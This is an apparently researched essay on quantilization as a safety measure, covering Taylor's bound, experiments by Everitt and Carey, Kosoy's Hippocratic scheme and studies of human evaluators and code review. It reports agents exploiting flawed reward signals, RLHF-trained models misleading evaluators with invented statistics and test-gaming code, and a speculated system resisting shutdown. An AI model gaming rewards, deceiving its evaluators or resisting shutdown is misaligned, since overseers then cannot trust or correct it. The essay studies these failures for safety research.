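In a long list of actions drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q belongs to the top-scoring share q, so an optimiser seldom has to look much further than the first 1/q entries to find one. Giving its position in the list takes roughly log₂(1/q) bits. An optimiser that could only send a message of about that length would therefore score about as well as the quantilizer. The message is about 7 bits long for q = 1% and about 20 bits for q of one in a million.

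One argument is that if a powerful optimiser would be dangerous even when it could send only a few bits, a quantilizer should worry us just as much. Short messages can certainly do damage, since a few bits that mean "run this program" can have very large effects.

But the optimiser in this comparison picks the best action from a list of about 1/q random draws. This is best-of-n with n = 1/q, so it has nearly the same limit on harm as the quantilizer. People are protected because the actions on the list are drawn from a trusted source. If the messages referred to arbitrary computer programs, the same 20 bits would give no such protection, because nobody trusts a program picked at random. The objection is right that a limit on bits doesn't make an optimiser safe, but Taylor's guarantee also depends on the base distribution.

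The comparison is still useful as a warning about small values of q. A single quantilizer with the 93 bits of choice that the chess engine still had after approval would have a q of about 10⁻²⁸, and no human source is trustworthy enough for a q that small.

### What happened when researchers built them

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that see a false reward in some situations. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. An ordinary agent would stay in the shower. The paper's quantilising agent explores every situation it can reach, picks one at random from those whose displayed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

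If at most 0.1% of situations display a false reward, the quantilizing agent's long-run average reward provably falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the threshold set at about 0.97, at least about 3% of all situations qualify, and even if every situation with a false reward is among them, the agent has roughly a 97% chance of picking one with a genuine reward. Under the same conditions, agents that simply maximize reward could fall short by almost 1.

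The proof assumes that the agent can reach every situation, can stay in any of them, and has many genuinely rewarding ones to choose from. Everitt and colleagues say that agents can rarely stay put outside toy problems, but argue that many good options may exist in practice. In a boat-racing game where an AI learned to circle in a lagoon hitting targets, circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race. They speculate that a quantilizing agent could give up that 20% and choose at random from a wide range of winning strategies.

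They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Either one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions lead to the most reward, spent almost all its time on the false tile. After a million steps, its observed reward was about 0.92, but its true reward averaged between 0.009 and 0.03.

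The quantilising agent observed a similar reward, but its true reward was much higher. Depending on the threshold, its true reward averaged 0.50 to 0.62 with two goal tiles and 0.67 to 0.77 with four. These averages are about what chance would give, since an agent equally likely to pick any of four good tiles and one false one should average 0.72. Individual runs varied widely because the agent either settled on a good tile or got stuck on the false one.

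With one goal tile, a fair pick should average 0.45, but the agent averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. All three thresholds should leave the same two tiles eligible, so the bound doesn't explain why the results varied so much. The experiment supports the basic idea when good options outnumber the false one, but is less convincing when they don't.

Everitt and colleagues also noticed a problem that matters for counting harmful actions. Because a single false situation can have many routes in and out, most high-reward plans may get their reward from the same one. Picking among those plans at random then only changes how the agent gets there. They solved this by making the plans get their reward from different situations, but they describe the resulting algorithm as unsuitable for practical use.

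Two years later, Carey's experiments used human demonstrations and three simple games with deliberately poor scoring rules. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line but was scored only on how far right it was. In another, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was scored on how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which players could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designer did not want.

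Carey trained one agent on each game to maximise the score, and others to imitate either all the human games or only the best-scoring share of them. The maximiser exploited the scoring in every game. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had a higher true score than the maximiser in all three games.

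Plain imitation was harder to beat. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 1% did much better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but larger values of q gave little improvement. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

The theory gave a guarantee for only one of the three games, pinball, because the hidden part of the value there could only be a loss. Yet quantilizing did not beat imitation in pinball. Carey suggests that the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers and learned from a sample of human play rather than the full distribution. The pinball data contained 380 games, so a network that imitated the best 1% would have learned from about four. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the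 difficulty of training on little data than about Taylor's theorem.

Developers can avoid part of that difficulty with today's language models by drawing a thousand responses from a model, scoring them and picking at random among the best ten. This keeps the factor of 100 without further training. But the base distribution is then the model's own output, and someone still has to establish how often the model produces harmful responses that score well.

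*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for language models that sounds similar to quantilization but works differently. Standard training on human feedback maximises the average reward, which may leave rare, catastrophic outputs poorly controlled. The proposed method lets a user target improvement at a chosen part of the reward distribution, such as the worst outputs. This could help with harmful responses that a reward model scores low. A quantilizer's limit also covers harmful responses that the reward model wrongly scores high, because the limit depends on how often the base distribution produces them, not on their scores.

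## Does the guarantee survive a long sequence of choices?

Taylor's limit of 1/q covers a single choice. An AI that does useful work makes many choices in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. The protection that remains depends on whether the AI quantilizes once, over whole plans, or separately at every step.

### Ten ordinary trades

To show what a pure maximiser might do, MIRI imagines a system that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores the risk of causing a crash. We can imagine a quantilizer with the same task that has bet on falling prices and trades once a day for ten days. Its base distribution describes a human trader who has a 10% chance each day of selling a large block of shares. One such sale does little, but ten in a row would start a panic. If the trader decides independently each day, the chance of ten in a row is one in 10 billion.

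Suppose the system quantilizes each day with q = 0.1, and the large sale scores highest every time. The sale fills the top tenth by itself, so the system sells every day and the crash is certain. On each day the sale was only ten times as likely as it would have been for the trader, so no single choice broke Taylor's limit. But the factors multiply. Over T steps,

probability of a sequence ≤ (its base probability)/qᵀ.

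If a system picks from the top 10% of actions (q = 0.1) at each of ten steps, it can make a sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. If it instead ranked complete ten-day plans and picked from the top 10%, it could make any plan at most ten times as likely, so the chance of this crash would be at most one in a billion.

Daily quantilization could match that protection only if q were about 0.79. The system could then discard just the worst 21% of its options each day, so it would trade much like the human.

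The multiplication doesn't always matter. Taylor considered a series of independent decisions whose scores and harms add up, such as packing unrelated parcels. The expected harm from each decision rises by a factor of at most 1/q, so the total does too, however many decisions there are. The total can rise by more than that when the harm comes from a combination of choices, or when one choice leads to a situation in which harmful choices are more common.

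Steiner recast his example of the AI that turns off the stars as a case of this kind. He argued that the bounds are much worse for repeated quantilization than for quantilizing over the whole game, and that this fits games in which the AI evaluates many actions better than people do. In a later discussion, he considered quantilization safe if it resembled a slightly lucky human, but thought that if pushed too hard, it would become an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviour to serve its own purposes. He thought repeating the steps might push it that far.

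Kosoy pointed out that quantilizing over whole plans, the seemingly obvious remedy, runs into difficulty on hard tasks. Suppose a user working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, and a one-in-10,000 chance of being misled into reporting a solution that doesn't work. Then about 99% of the plans that end in a report of success are failures. A quantilizer that discarded every plan ending in a report of failure could still go wrong almost every time.

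### Kosoy's short manoeuvres

Kosoy's answer was to let the AI choose in short steps but to change what it scores. The method, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, is meant to keep the AI from leaving its user worse off than they would be alone. The user and the AI share one output, such as a keyboard, and at any moment the AI can either act or let the user act.

1. The user reports a timeline, which gives their chances of success and failure over various periods if they carry on alone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote an explanation of Kosoy's work, gives the example of a user who sees a 0.01% chance of succeeding in the next hour, a 0.01% chance of failing, and a 99.98% chance of still being at work.
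2. The AI, which has watched the user work, predicts what the user might do over a short period and what they would report at the end of it.
3. The AI quantilizes over these possible manoeuvres, with the user's own behaviour as the base distribution. The score is the chance of eventual success that the user would report when the manoeuvre ends.
4. The AI carries out the manoeuvre it has picked. The plan it has evaluated then returns to the user's own policy, meaning whatever the user would do without help.
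5. The user reports a new timeline. If it still shows little risk of failing soon, the AI can begin another manoeuvre.

The reported risk of failing soon also determines q. Kosoy counts manipulation of the user as a failure, so a low reported risk means the user is unlikely to be manipulated in the next hour, and the AI can select more strongly. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, fixed their agent's threshold in advance and left open how an agent might adjust it from experience.

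An earlier design by Kosoy assumed that the user never does anything irreversibly disastrous. Byrnes illustrates the problem with a user who plays Russian roulette once and survives. An AI that treats whatever the user does as safe might sign them up for more rounds. Timeline-driven learning assumes only that such acts are rare in the short term and that the user knows roughly how rare.

### The brownie

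In another of Byrnes's examples, the user might eat a cannabis brownie, which would make them much more optimistic about their task but much less likely to complete it. An AI that maximised the user's later report would choose the brownie.

Suppose the user has a 1% chance of eating an intoxicating brownie in the next hour. If the AI draws five possible hours from the user's policy and picks the one that would end with the most optimistic report, it picks the brownie whenever at least one of the five hours includes it. That happens with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, so the brownie becomes at most five times as likely. At least 95% of the time, the AI picks the best of five sober hours, which should be better than an ordinary one.

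Whether the user gains from the AI's help depends on how much better the best of five sober hours is than the one they would have had alone. Suppose the user has a 30% chance of finishing the task after a sober hour and no chance after a brownie. Alone, their overall chance is 0.99 × 30%, or 29.7%. With the AI's help, it is at least 95.1% of their chance after the best of five sober hours, so they gain if that hour gives them more than about a 31.2% chance.

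Byrnes first derived the 1% from the user's confidence. Someone who gives themselves a 99% chance of eventual success can't expect to eat the brownie more than 1% of the time. Kosoy said this was about right, but that people usually want an AI's help with tasks they expect to fail at. If a user expects only a 5% chance of eventual success, that figure allows up to a 95% chance of being misled along the way. But the same user may be nearly certain of not failing within the hour, which is enough for the guarantee to cover one short manoeuvre. Byrnes's later explanation uses the short-term figure.

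### Adding up the risk of corruption

Corruption, in this scheme, means that someone or something manipulates the user into entering a false report, or tampers with the channel that carries it. If the user's own policy leads to corruption during a manoeuvre with probability ε, then Taylor's limit gives

probability of corruption in the AI's manoeuvre ≤ ε/q.

One participant asked whether q should therefore be about twice ε. Kosoy replied that it should probably be much more than that. Under the formula, the chance of corruption could still be 50% when q is twice ε.

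With ε = 10⁻⁵ and q = 0.01, the chance of corruption is at most 0.1% per manoeuvre. Over 50 manoeuvres it is at most 5%, if the user's own risk is no higher than 10⁻⁵ at the start of each one.

| User's risk of corruption per manoeuvre | q | Limit per manoeuvre | Limit over 50 manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

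The 5% is consistent with the arithmetic of the ten trades, by which 50 choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as before. The whole sequence may be one that the user would never have produced. But if the user's risk of corruption is low from every position the AI reaches, each manoeuvre can add only a little to the total, so the risks add instead of multiplying.

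That condition can fail gradually. A user might become corrupted in ten hourly steps, relying a little more on a bad adviser each time, with a 10% probability of taking each further step. In each of the first nine hours, the user cannot complete the process within the hour, so a quantilizer with q = 10% may take every step if each makes the user more hopeful. In the tenth hour the user's own risk is 10%, and dividing it by q gives an upper limit of 100% on the quantilizer's risk. The scheme is still safe if the user reports the 10% risk, because the AI will then select less strongly or hand over control. But after nine hours of learning to trust a bad adviser, the user may not report it.

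Even without gradual manipulation, a risk of one in 100,000 is hard to establish. By the rule of thumb for events that have never occurred, supporting that figure would take about 300,000 manoeuvres without corruption, or about 150 years of full-time work at an hour each. The user would therefore have to estimate the risk by reasoning. If the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the limit over 50 manoeuvres rises from 5% to 50%, as the table shows.

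The AI's predictions must also be good. Byrnes accepts that if they are accurate, the system is no more dangerous than the user working alone, and that a known limit on their errors would be enough for the proof. But he questions how the predictor would be built. To predict a user who is writing about AI safety and is about to have an original idea, the AI has to come up with the idea independently and work out where it leads. Byrnes suspects that only a system that actively pursues better ideas could do this, and that such a system might try to stop people from switching it off because that would end the pursuit. Kosoy agrees that learning at this level involves choosing what to think about, and is trying to include this in the theory, but doesn't think it invalidates the approach.

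### How the exchange ended

Kosoy explained that the AI scores each manoeuvre by the user's estimates, not by a goal of its own. Steiner accepted that he had misread the scheme, but added that scoring this way "puts a lot of weight on these estimates". In the later discussion, he credited Kosoy with showing him that the method avoids the problem of repetition because it relies on the human to estimate how well things are going.

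A remote goal such as putting out the stars isn't part of the score, so the AI has no reason to prefer steps that lead towards it. Repeated selection can still take the user far from anything they would have done alone, but it moves them towards whatever makes them more confident.

### When the user is simply wrong

Kosoy allows for corruption to make a user's report differ from their real estimate. The real estimate can also be wrong. A chess player whom nobody has manipulated may see two extra pawns and report a 70% chance of winning, after missing an attack that will win the game for the opponent.

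Such mistakes are also divided by q, but the rate being divided is far higher. Suppose that 2% of a player's unaided three-move manoeuvres end in a lost position that the player sincerely believes is winning. For a quantilizer with q = 10%, the chance could be as high as 20% per manoeuvre. With q = 1%, the formula gives 200%, which sets no limit. To match the 0.1% limit on corruption at that q, the player could make such a mistake at most once in 100,000 manoeuvres, and no one judges chess positions that accurately.

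These are worst cases, and a user can do much better by being well calibrated, meaning that they succeed about 70% of the time when they report a 70% chance. Suppose this holds for the manoeuvres available from the current position, and the AI draws several of them at random and picks the one with the highest report. Because the AI chose using only the reports, the chosen report is still right on average, and the improvement is real. This holds even if the user's reasons are entirely mistaken. A player who says 70% because of the extra pawns, but wins 70% of the time because of something else, is no worse off for the mistake, and the happy surprises that worried Steiner do no harm in this case.

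The same difficulty arises with each later manoeuvre. A player's 70% forecasts might come true 70% of the time over 1,000 of their own games, but only 40% of the time in a type of position that arose in five of them, too few to affect the average much. If that type of position also makes the player optimistic, repeatedly selecting the manoeuvres they are most optimistic about could make it the usual one. The player's record is good evidence about the games they play alone, but repeated selection produces different games.

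New reports correct some of these errors. If an attack fails, the player sees it and lowers their estimate, and the AI looks for moves that would raise it again. This works where mistakes show up quickly and leave time to recover. A builder who overrates the foundations of a house may report steady progress for months while the walls go up, and by the time cracks appear, the AI has chosen dozens of actions based on the same error.

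Steiner described Kosoy's approach as solving the whole problem for humans with many convenient properties, then removing those properties. Kosoy agreed that this was fairly accurate. One earlier design required the best action to be the user's most likely one. The next required only that users sometimes take the best action and never do anything disastrous. Timeline-driven learning requires even less, but it still assumes an uncorrupted user who makes sound estimates, and that assumption is still to be removed. Kosoy presented the repeated manoeuvres as a proof that a useful AI could meet the Hippocratic principle, and expected that better strategies might exist.

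### Limiting the whole run

Kosoy had earlier extended quantilization to long sequences in a way that does cover sincere mistakes. The extension uses a finite Markov decision process, a model that specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. A reference policy, such as the user's, serves as the base distribution.

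The reward may overrate some states, and nobody knows which. We know only η, the average amount by which it overrates the states that the reference policy visits, counting overestimates and ignoring underestimates. For any policy the AI might follow, compare the share of time that it spends in each state with the share that the reference policy spends there, and call the largest of these ratios R. In the worst case, the errors all lie in the state with the largest ratio, so the value that the policy can guarantee is

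average reward − η × R.

The policy that maximizes this is called quantilal. Imitating the user exactly gives R = 1, so the deduction is only η. But if a policy spends half its time in a state where the user spends one ten-thousandth of theirs, R is 5,000. Even if η is only 0.001, the deduction is then 5, more than any policy can earn when rewards run from 0 to 1.

This prevents the crash in the trading example. A policy that sells on all ten days reaches the state "ten large sales in a row" 10¹⁰ times as often as the trader does. Each sale is still ordinary on its own, but the ratio applies to the states the sales lead to. Even an average overestimate of one in a million would produce a deduction of 10,000.

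A quantilal policy no longer amounts to picking from the top share of a list, but Kosoy proved that a computer can find one in polynomial time. There is always one that depends only on the current state and the time, so the AI needn't keep track of the whole history. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it must in general include some randomness.

The protection depends on what the model's states record. If they contained only the latest trade, ten sales in a row would look like one common state visited ten times. The calculation also requires knowing the process, the reference policy and η. Kosoy planned to extend the method to processes the AI has to learn and to reference policies it learns by watching an adviser.

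A limit on the whole run also limits how much the AI can help. Suppose a player facing a grandmaster spends 0.1% of the time in winning positions. A policy with R no higher than 10 could spend at most 1% of the time in them. Repeated manoeuvres could achieve far more, because they don't limit how far the whole game departs from the player's own. For the same reason, they depend on the player judging well in positions the player has seldom seen.

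## How often do people approve good actions for the wrong reasons?

Steiner suspected that people would be wrong about why a move is good for a very large share of the chess moves that they and a much stronger engine both rank highly. Counting how often people reach the right verdict can't test this, because that count includes approvals given for the wrong reasons. A researcher also has to know why the evaluator approved the move and what made it good.

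### What a direct measurement needs

A researcher could ask a player to judge moves that an engine proposes. For each move, the player says whether they approve, writes down the next few moves they expect, and explains what the move will achieve. They must do this before seeing how the game continues, because afterwards they could give the reason that turned out to be right. The researcher then compares the player's expected continuation with the engine's main line, the best sequence of moves it has found for both sides.

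In the bishop example, the player would write that the bishop takes the pawn next turn, but in the engine's main line the bishop would stay where it is and keep blocking the attack on the king.

A mismatch between the two lines doesn't always mean the player is mistaken. Suppose someone approves a rook move because it threatens checkmate. The opponent will prevent the checkmate, so it won't appear in the engine's main line, but the threat may still be the point of the move because the opponent has to use a turn to stop it. The researcher can check by changing the position to remove the threat. If the rook move is then no better than the alternatives, the player's reason was right. In the bishop example, the move would keep its full advantage over the alternatives if the researcher removed the pawn, but would lose that advantage if the researcher removed the attack on the king.

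The test also needs bad moves, because otherwise a player who approves everything would have a perfect record. Suppose two players each judge 80 good moves and 20 bad ones. Both approve 70 of the good moves and 5 of the bad ones, so 85% of their verdicts are correct. The first player gives the right reason for 60 of the 70 good moves they approved, and the second for only 20. The first player is right for the wrong reasons in 14% of correct approvals, and the second in 71%.

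Errors can be rare among the moves people usually play but common among the moves a selector ranks highest, so the researcher would need a sample of each. If the true error rate is near 30%, a sample of about 320 approved good moves would be enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points.

Asking people for a reason may change their verdict. A player who has to write down a continuation may calculate more carefully than one who only clicks yes, and the measured rate would then understate how often people ordinarily approve for the wrong reasons. Comparison with a second group that gives verdicts without reasons would show whether asking improves accuracy.

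None of the studies below scores people's reasons this way. Most count mistaken verdicts, so they give only indirect evidence of how often a correct verdict is based on a mistake.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, could learn new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from those it rejected, and called each pattern a concept. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. About 1.7% of the concepts passed both filters.

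Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't tell them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
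|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Some of the world's best players thus failed to find AlphaZero's move three times out of four at first. That figure can't be used as an error rate for ordinary chess, because the researchers looked for positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. It also measures whether players can find a move, which is harder than judging one someone else proposes. Because all four are top players, their scores don't show how error rates differ between strong and weak players.

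The puzzle scores count every correct move, whether or not the player's reason for it was correct. A grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move but missed the idea behind it would still have scored a point.

One of the puzzles shows how a player could approve the right move without understanding it. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero, playing White, first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, and several moves later AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Schut and colleagues say that White would be lost after the same sacrifice if the pawn had not advanced. A player who judged the move to g5 might well approve it as an ordinary attacking move. If they wrote down the continuation they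 expected, it would be clear whether they had seen the move's purpose.

The grandmasters wrote summaries of their thinking at every stage, so some of the material for a direct measurement exists. Schut and colleagues published some of the comments but scored only the moves.

Without scores for the reasons, it is hard to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. A grandmaster who noticed that the natural move was usually wrong could have found more of AlphaZero's moves without better understanding why they worked. The researchers think players this experienced are less susceptible to such priming than others. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept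 because there were so few participants.

### Approving wrong answers

There is much more evidence about people approving things they should reject. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this changes when a model learns from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model trains against a reward model.

In one task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage, a model's answer, and the model's argument for it. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the correct answers and compared people's verdicts on each model's output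 before and after RLHF.

For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that students usually tried only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
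|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the models got hardly any better at the tasks. With the task-specific reward, people judging the answers were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier.

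These percentages may not apply to current models, which are far stronger than the two small ones tested. The evaluators also had only a few minutes, and only ten people judged the programs. But the result establishes that an evaluator's error rate depends partly on how the model was trained. The same kind of evaluator made many more mistakes after training had selected for outputs that people would approve. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

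The approval figures measure mistaken verdicts, whatever the evaluator's reason. Wen and colleagues used people's explanations only to understand how the model had misled them. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and the evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". If the model had used the same statistics to support the right answer, the evaluator would presumably have approved that too, and the study would have counted the approval as a correct judgement.

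The students' verdicts also correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. This suggests that the students were responding more to success on easy cases than to correctness itself, though the gap isn't large and the two measures overlap, since correct programs also pass the simple tests.

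A student who approves a program because it passed their tests is right that it passed, but passing those tests may have little to do with whether the program works. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but failed in a way the evaluator could easily spot. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, which left the students more dependent on their tests.

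### How many correct approvals are luck?

We can roughly estimate how many correct approvals were luck from the rate of mistaken approvals, if we assume that an evaluator sometimes sees whether a program is correct and otherwise judges it by its general appearance. We also have to assume that appearance leads them to approve correct and incorrect programs equally often.

The students approved 47.9% of the wrong programs in the comparison after RLHF. Under this assumption, they would also have approved 47.9% of the correct programs on appearance alone. Even if they approved every correct program, nearly half of those approvals would then have been luck, in the sense that the students would have approved a wrong program just as readily. If they approved only 80% of the correct programs, the share would be 47.9/80, or about 60%. In general, on this assumption,

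share of correct approvals that are luck = (approval rate for wrong outputs)/(approval rate for correct outputs).

By the same calculation, at least 29.6% of correct approvals were luck for the programs before RLHF, and at least 70.2% were luck for the answers after training on general preferences. When Anthropic tested its coding agent's permission prompts, 910 of 1,053 people approved a dangerous command, so at least 86% of approvals of safe commands would have been luck.

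These estimates could easily be too high. Wen and colleagues calculated the approval rates for wrong outputs only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, which were probably harder than average. Training had also favoured wrong programs that look right, and students may approve such programs on appearance more often than they do plain, correct ones. The estimates could also be too low. Students who rely on tests should approve correct programs on that basis more often than wrong ones, because only a correct program passes every valid test.

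An approval can be luck in this sense without resting on a false belief. A student who is 75% confident in a program after three tests may know that they can't tell whether it handles difficult cases. Another student may be sure that the program works because of a feature that does nothing. We could tell these students apart only if they stated their reasons. The calculation is therefore best read as an estimate of how often approval didn't depend on correctness, and people who are right for the wrong reasons are an unknown share of those cases.

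The size of the estimates makes Steiner's suspicion more plausible, at least when people have little time and a model has learned what they approve. We can't tell from the estimates whether the same holds for chess players with a good engine and an hour to think.

### Does a false belief about the AI change the verdict?

Evaluators can also misjudge the AI system itself. For example, a self-driving car might be able to reach its destination by a road along the edge of a cliff or by a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it sometimes swerves. Someone who watches the car drive the cliff road without trouble may prefer that route because they overestimate the car's skill.

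In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's preferences. One group of participants watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, a second watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, a car drove the same route legally, once faster and once more cautiously.

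People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the safe video. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would give the more cautious answers about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

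The comparison uses 46 people in each group, out of 259 who took part. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and used only answers given with extreme confidence. This reduces noise, but the result may not apply to people who are less sure.

These results can't be sorted into the four combinations of verdict and reason, because no pair of clips had a correct answer. The experiment does support an assumption behind all four, that a person's background beliefs help determine the verdict. Everyone saw clips drawn from the same set, so the difference between the groups must have come from what people thought the car might do elsewhere.

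The small difference between the groups isn't entirely reassuring, because many people gave similar answers after watching videos that suggested opposite things about the car's ability. If they relied on those videos, at least one group must have based its answers on a mistaken view of the car. But some people may have ignored the videos and judged only the clips they saw afterward, in which case a false belief about the car didn't affect their answers.

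A simulation in the same paper shows that a false belief can lead to better results than a true one. Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with two cliffs, using preferences from a simulated evaluator who assumed that the agent would move at random a certain share of the time. They varied both the assumed share and the real one. True beliefs gave the best results when the real share was 0%, 30% or 50%. When it was 10%, however, the agent earned an average return of 3.11 with an evaluator who wrongly assumed 0%, and 1.47 with one who correctly assumed 10%.

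Because of this exception, researchers can't reliably detect mistaken evaluators by comparing returns. When the real share was 10%, the false belief produced the better return. At 50%, the same false belief produced a return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for the true one. The simulation involved no people, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. It shows only that good results don't rule out a mistaken evaluator, even when the researcher controls everything else.

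### What merged code can tell us

Software companies have extensive records of people approving AI work. A developer or an AI system proposes a change to a program as a pull request. Reviewers may comment on it, and if they approve it, someone merges it into the program. If the change causes trouble, a developer may later revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each person had about twice as many to review.

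People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests over the period and commented less often when they did. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a human comment therefore fell from about 44% to 31%. About half of all pull requests received human approval without any comment throughout the period. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

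Yet the usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider a slight drift, and the share that were reverts declined slightly. Over the next week or two, authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Merge rates measure how often reviewers approve changes, and reverts reveal some of the mistaken approvals. Neither shows whether a reviewer understood a good change or approved it on a false idea of how it worked. Suppose an AI writes good changes 98% of the time, and developers eventually revert one in four of the bad changes that get merged. A team that approves everything would merge 100% of the changes and revert 0.5% of them. A team whose reviewers catch half of the bad changes would merge 99% and revert about 0.25%. A busy company could easily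 miss that difference, and it doesn't measure how either team judged the good changes.

Reverts are an even weaker guide than this suggests. He and colleagues warn that counting reverts misses defects nobody has noticed, and that a growing volume of pull requests dilutes the share that are reverts. They also found that AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. That figure measures how often AI-authored pull requests undid earlier changes, so it isn't evidence that developers had to undo the AI's work less often.

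The fall in written comments offers some evidence of how much human approval contributed. If reviewers' comments had been catching many serious defects, losing almost half of those comments should have led to more reverts. One explanation for why it didn't is that most changes were good whether or not anyone examined them closely, so many past approvals were correct but made little difference. Another is that automated reviewers caught the defects people used to catch. The fall in comments and the shift to automated review happened over the same months, so it's impossible to tell from the company's records which explanation is right.

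Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. This suggests that the company's reviewers gave at least some of this code more attention rather than simply approving it, even as the overall share they commented on fell.

Studies of other projects differ widely on how often anyone reviews code changes made by or with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks. By this definition, people reviewed 71.4% of the merged AI changes in the sample in October 2025 and 66.5% in November. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written changes merged without review fell from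 over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written changes. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review.

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* calculates a rate for each project and then combines the rates, so that the largest projects don't dominate, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* pools all the changes. The figures also depend on the mix of projects and the definition of AI involvement.

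A change that nobody reviewed shouldn't count as an approval for the wrong reasons, because nobody evaluated it. A low rate of review might even be sensible where little can go wrong. Among projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. This suggests that developers choose what to review according to risk. They can misjudge that risk, for instance if a change to a test removes the only check that would have caught a later bug.

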